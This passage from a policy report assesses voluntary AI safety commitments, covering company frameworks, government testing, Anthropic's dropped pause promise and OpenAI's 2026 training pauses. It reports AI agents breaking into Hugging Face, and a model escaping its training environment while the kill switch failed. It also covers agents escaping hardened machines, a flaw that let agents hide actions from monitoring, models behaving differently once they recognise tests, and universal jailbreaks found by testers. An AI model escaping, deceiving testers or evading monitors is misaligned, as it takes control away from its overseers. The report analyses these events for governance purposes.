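These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its model weights well but did not say so publicly, perhaps for security reasons, would score zero on that measure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could also earn a point for a policy that its staff ignored.

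The study cannot show that the commitments caused the companies' conduct either, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed and no comparison group of non-signatories. Their automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could include practices that began up to six months before the first companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another selection effect. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies might have done this without the commitments because it also advertises the models.

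The researchers recommend that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report explaining what they did to meet it. A report that also identified what the company had changed would be much better evidence than a count of good practices.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety policies

Sixteen companies made more precise promises in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories, none of them from an ASEAN country, included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, China's Zhipu, and South Korea's Samsung and Naver.

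By the end of February 2025, ten of the 16 signatories had published at least a draft policy. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. Three of the ten policies can't be attributed to the Seoul commitments because they predate the summit. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit. In its progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which dated from December 2023. But six others (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published in the month of the deadline, nine months after signing. That timing is hard to explain unless the commitment influenced at least when they published.

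*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that these policies tend to include conditions for halting development, testing schedules, and plans for internal and external oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them.

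Outside assessors have found the thresholds weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared 12 policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the policies scored between 8% and 35%. Most set neither a numerical limit on risk nor a capability level at which the company would pause development. Aviation may be too strict a standard for such a young field, but a promise to stop at a threshold does little to constrain a company that has not defined the threshold.

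Follow-through has been uneven too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finalising its draft policy. It launched Grok 4 that July and published a safety report on the model in August. The parliamentarians could quote a text that Google had signed, but no one had the power to penalise either company.

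### Government testing before release

Government testers can see information that companies do not publish. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its US counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in 2025.

Developers were slow to give governments access to their models. At the 2023 Bletchley summit in England, leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that the UK institute had no early access to most of their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Wang and colleagues found no such agreement, as of the end of 2024, at the other 14 companies they studied.

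In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a near-final model, sometimes with safeguards removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The testers might ask it to break into a practice network or plan a biological experiment. They also try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They report their results to the developer, which decides whether to launch. The developer also decides what they can test and for how long, and the time can be short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some of its own staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4.

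A poor test result does not necessarily delay a model's release. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and both found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards they tested. Neither institute reported a delay. Other models had similar weaknesses at the time, so delaying this one might have made little difference to public safety.

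There are better examples from 2025. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of the report. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any forbidden request, led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching them.

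These are among the best documented cases of voluntary testing changing a frontier product. They plausibly meet the definition of a constraint, because the companies had not found the flaws themselves and users received a product with tighter safeguards. However, the accounts come from the companies, which prefer to publicise problems they have fixed. The accounts also describe repairs, and neither company said that a government test had delayed or stopped a launch.

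The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Developers had improved their safeguards, probably in part because of government testing.

Singapore belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes. Wang and colleagues note that the network's first working meeting, in November 2024, covered synthetic content, foundation model testing and risk assessment. Members have since run joint tests. In one, led by Singapore and Japan, they tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Malay. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, which would be useful for a bank in Kuala Lumpur to know. But the exercise could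 not have delayed a release, because the models were already public and the aim was to improve testing methods.

Private evaluators now get the closest access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In a pilot review of OpenAI earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

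### Models that recognise tests

Even a tester with plenty of time can get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use. In random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people.

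Recognizing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found in 2025 that models were less likely to act covertly when they treated a situation as a test in their written reasoning.

Tests can understate how often a model disobeys a safety rule if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model disobeys the rule in 5% of tasks it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will observe disobedience in only 1% of them. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

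Testers can build more realistic scenarios or read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Rost adds that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Testers of frontier models can't count on secrecy, as Europe's cyber tests of banks did, so they also need to monitor models after release.

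### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the most demanding policies of any developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was built on conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add a specified set of safeguards. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

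Anthropic's policy seems to have affected at least one group of its products. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and replies for dangerous content. The company activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, so customers used models that blocked more material than they otherwise might have. The evidence for the policy's effect is Anthropic's own account. Some competitors added similar filters, either because Anthropic had set an example or because any careful developer would have done so by then.

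Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old policy with the new one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause in development and release | No promise to pause |
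| Existing safeguards against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| Protection of weights against hostile states | Promised for a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own | Anthropic need not adopt the stricter ones |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

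Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, Anthropic expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

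Competition discourages any one developer from pausing alone. Suppose five developers are each about to build a model that could help terrorists. If one stops for six months, the other four still endanger the public, and the careful developer loses customers and perhaps its best researchers. The danger is postponed only if all five stop. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Williams and Freund also relay the company's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause.

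Many critics regarded the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded laboratories' safety commitments were worth almost nothing. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to act, which a risk report is much less likely to do.

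Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy on closer study, partly because they had always doubted that the company would actually pause. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to maintain a promise it won't honor. This is persuasive up to a point, but Anthropic had let many people believe that its promise was firmer than it was, and it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The new policy requires outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

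The episode also shows how little force the Seoul commitments had. Anthropic had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That is difficult to reconcile with a policy that no longer promises to pause. The commitments contain no procedure for dealing with a signatory that changes its mind. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and late May 2026.

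### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

A few months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, the kind of pause Anthropic had stopped promising. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

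OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also expanded its automatic monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

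The new controls did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred frontier training from the live internet.

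The pauses constrained training, but their effect on deployment is harder to judge. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for it was straining the company's computers. Customers received Astra within five weeks of OpenAI's warning about its capabilities. Without the pause, they might have received it sooner or with weaker safeguards, but OpenAI has not published the original launch date.

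There is little sign that an outside voluntary framework caused either pause. OpenAI attributed the first to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The incident seems to have mattered more, since OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs before it reached its conclusion about Astra. The Preparedness Framework probably helped OpenAI decide which safeguards Astra needed, but that framework predates the Seoul summit. The September pause followed a clear failure of containment, which would have given any developer reason to stop.

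California law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published in May and explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code. American legislators were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an August news report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI may have expected a second serious incident to bring lawsuits or stricter legislation. Public statements don't show how much these legal concerns influenced the decision, but none of them mentions an ASEAN guide or a Singaporean toolkit.

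The pauses also complicate Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would do a company too much harm. OpenAI stopped twice and still had more demand than it could serve. But each pause was short, and OpenAI could expect to resume once it had secured its systems. An open-ended pause while competitors continued would have hurt it far more. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach.

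On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Both pauses began before the accord existed, so it cannot have caused them.

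OpenAI has since made its internal rules stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those prepared by aviation and nuclear companies. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews could delay a launch, but OpenAI conducts them itself and can change the rules.

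### Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing

Some developers now want governments to impose binding rules on all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can also start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When new employees join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Voluntary standards could plausibly spread this way without customers or regulators, but the evidence is one chief executive's experience, and the process helps least with practices that slow a company down.

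Amodei therefore proposed five elements for a US law in November 2026.

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without pause. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
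- The government could control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps towards the five principles. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise sets no threshold for pausing, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had broken it.

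Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that large companies can use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. If audits, evaluators and extra staff cost $40 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 40%. Anthropic would also have an advantage if the law required practices it had already adopted.

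This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as California does for most of its requirements, but a weaker reason to reject the whole plan. An exemption also has drawbacks, since a small company could build a dangerous model and a growing one would face a sudden expense when it outgrew the exemption. The speed limit is also an odd way to protect a market leader, because the developer with the strongest model would often be the first to have to wait, and its competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details, particularly who would choose the evaluators and who could change the tests.

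The accord might also lead to a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. The six signatories have already accepted its commitments, so they would probably resist such a law less than they would Amodei's speed limit. But the law could require internal controls, audits and board oversight without giving anyone outside a company the power to stop a release.
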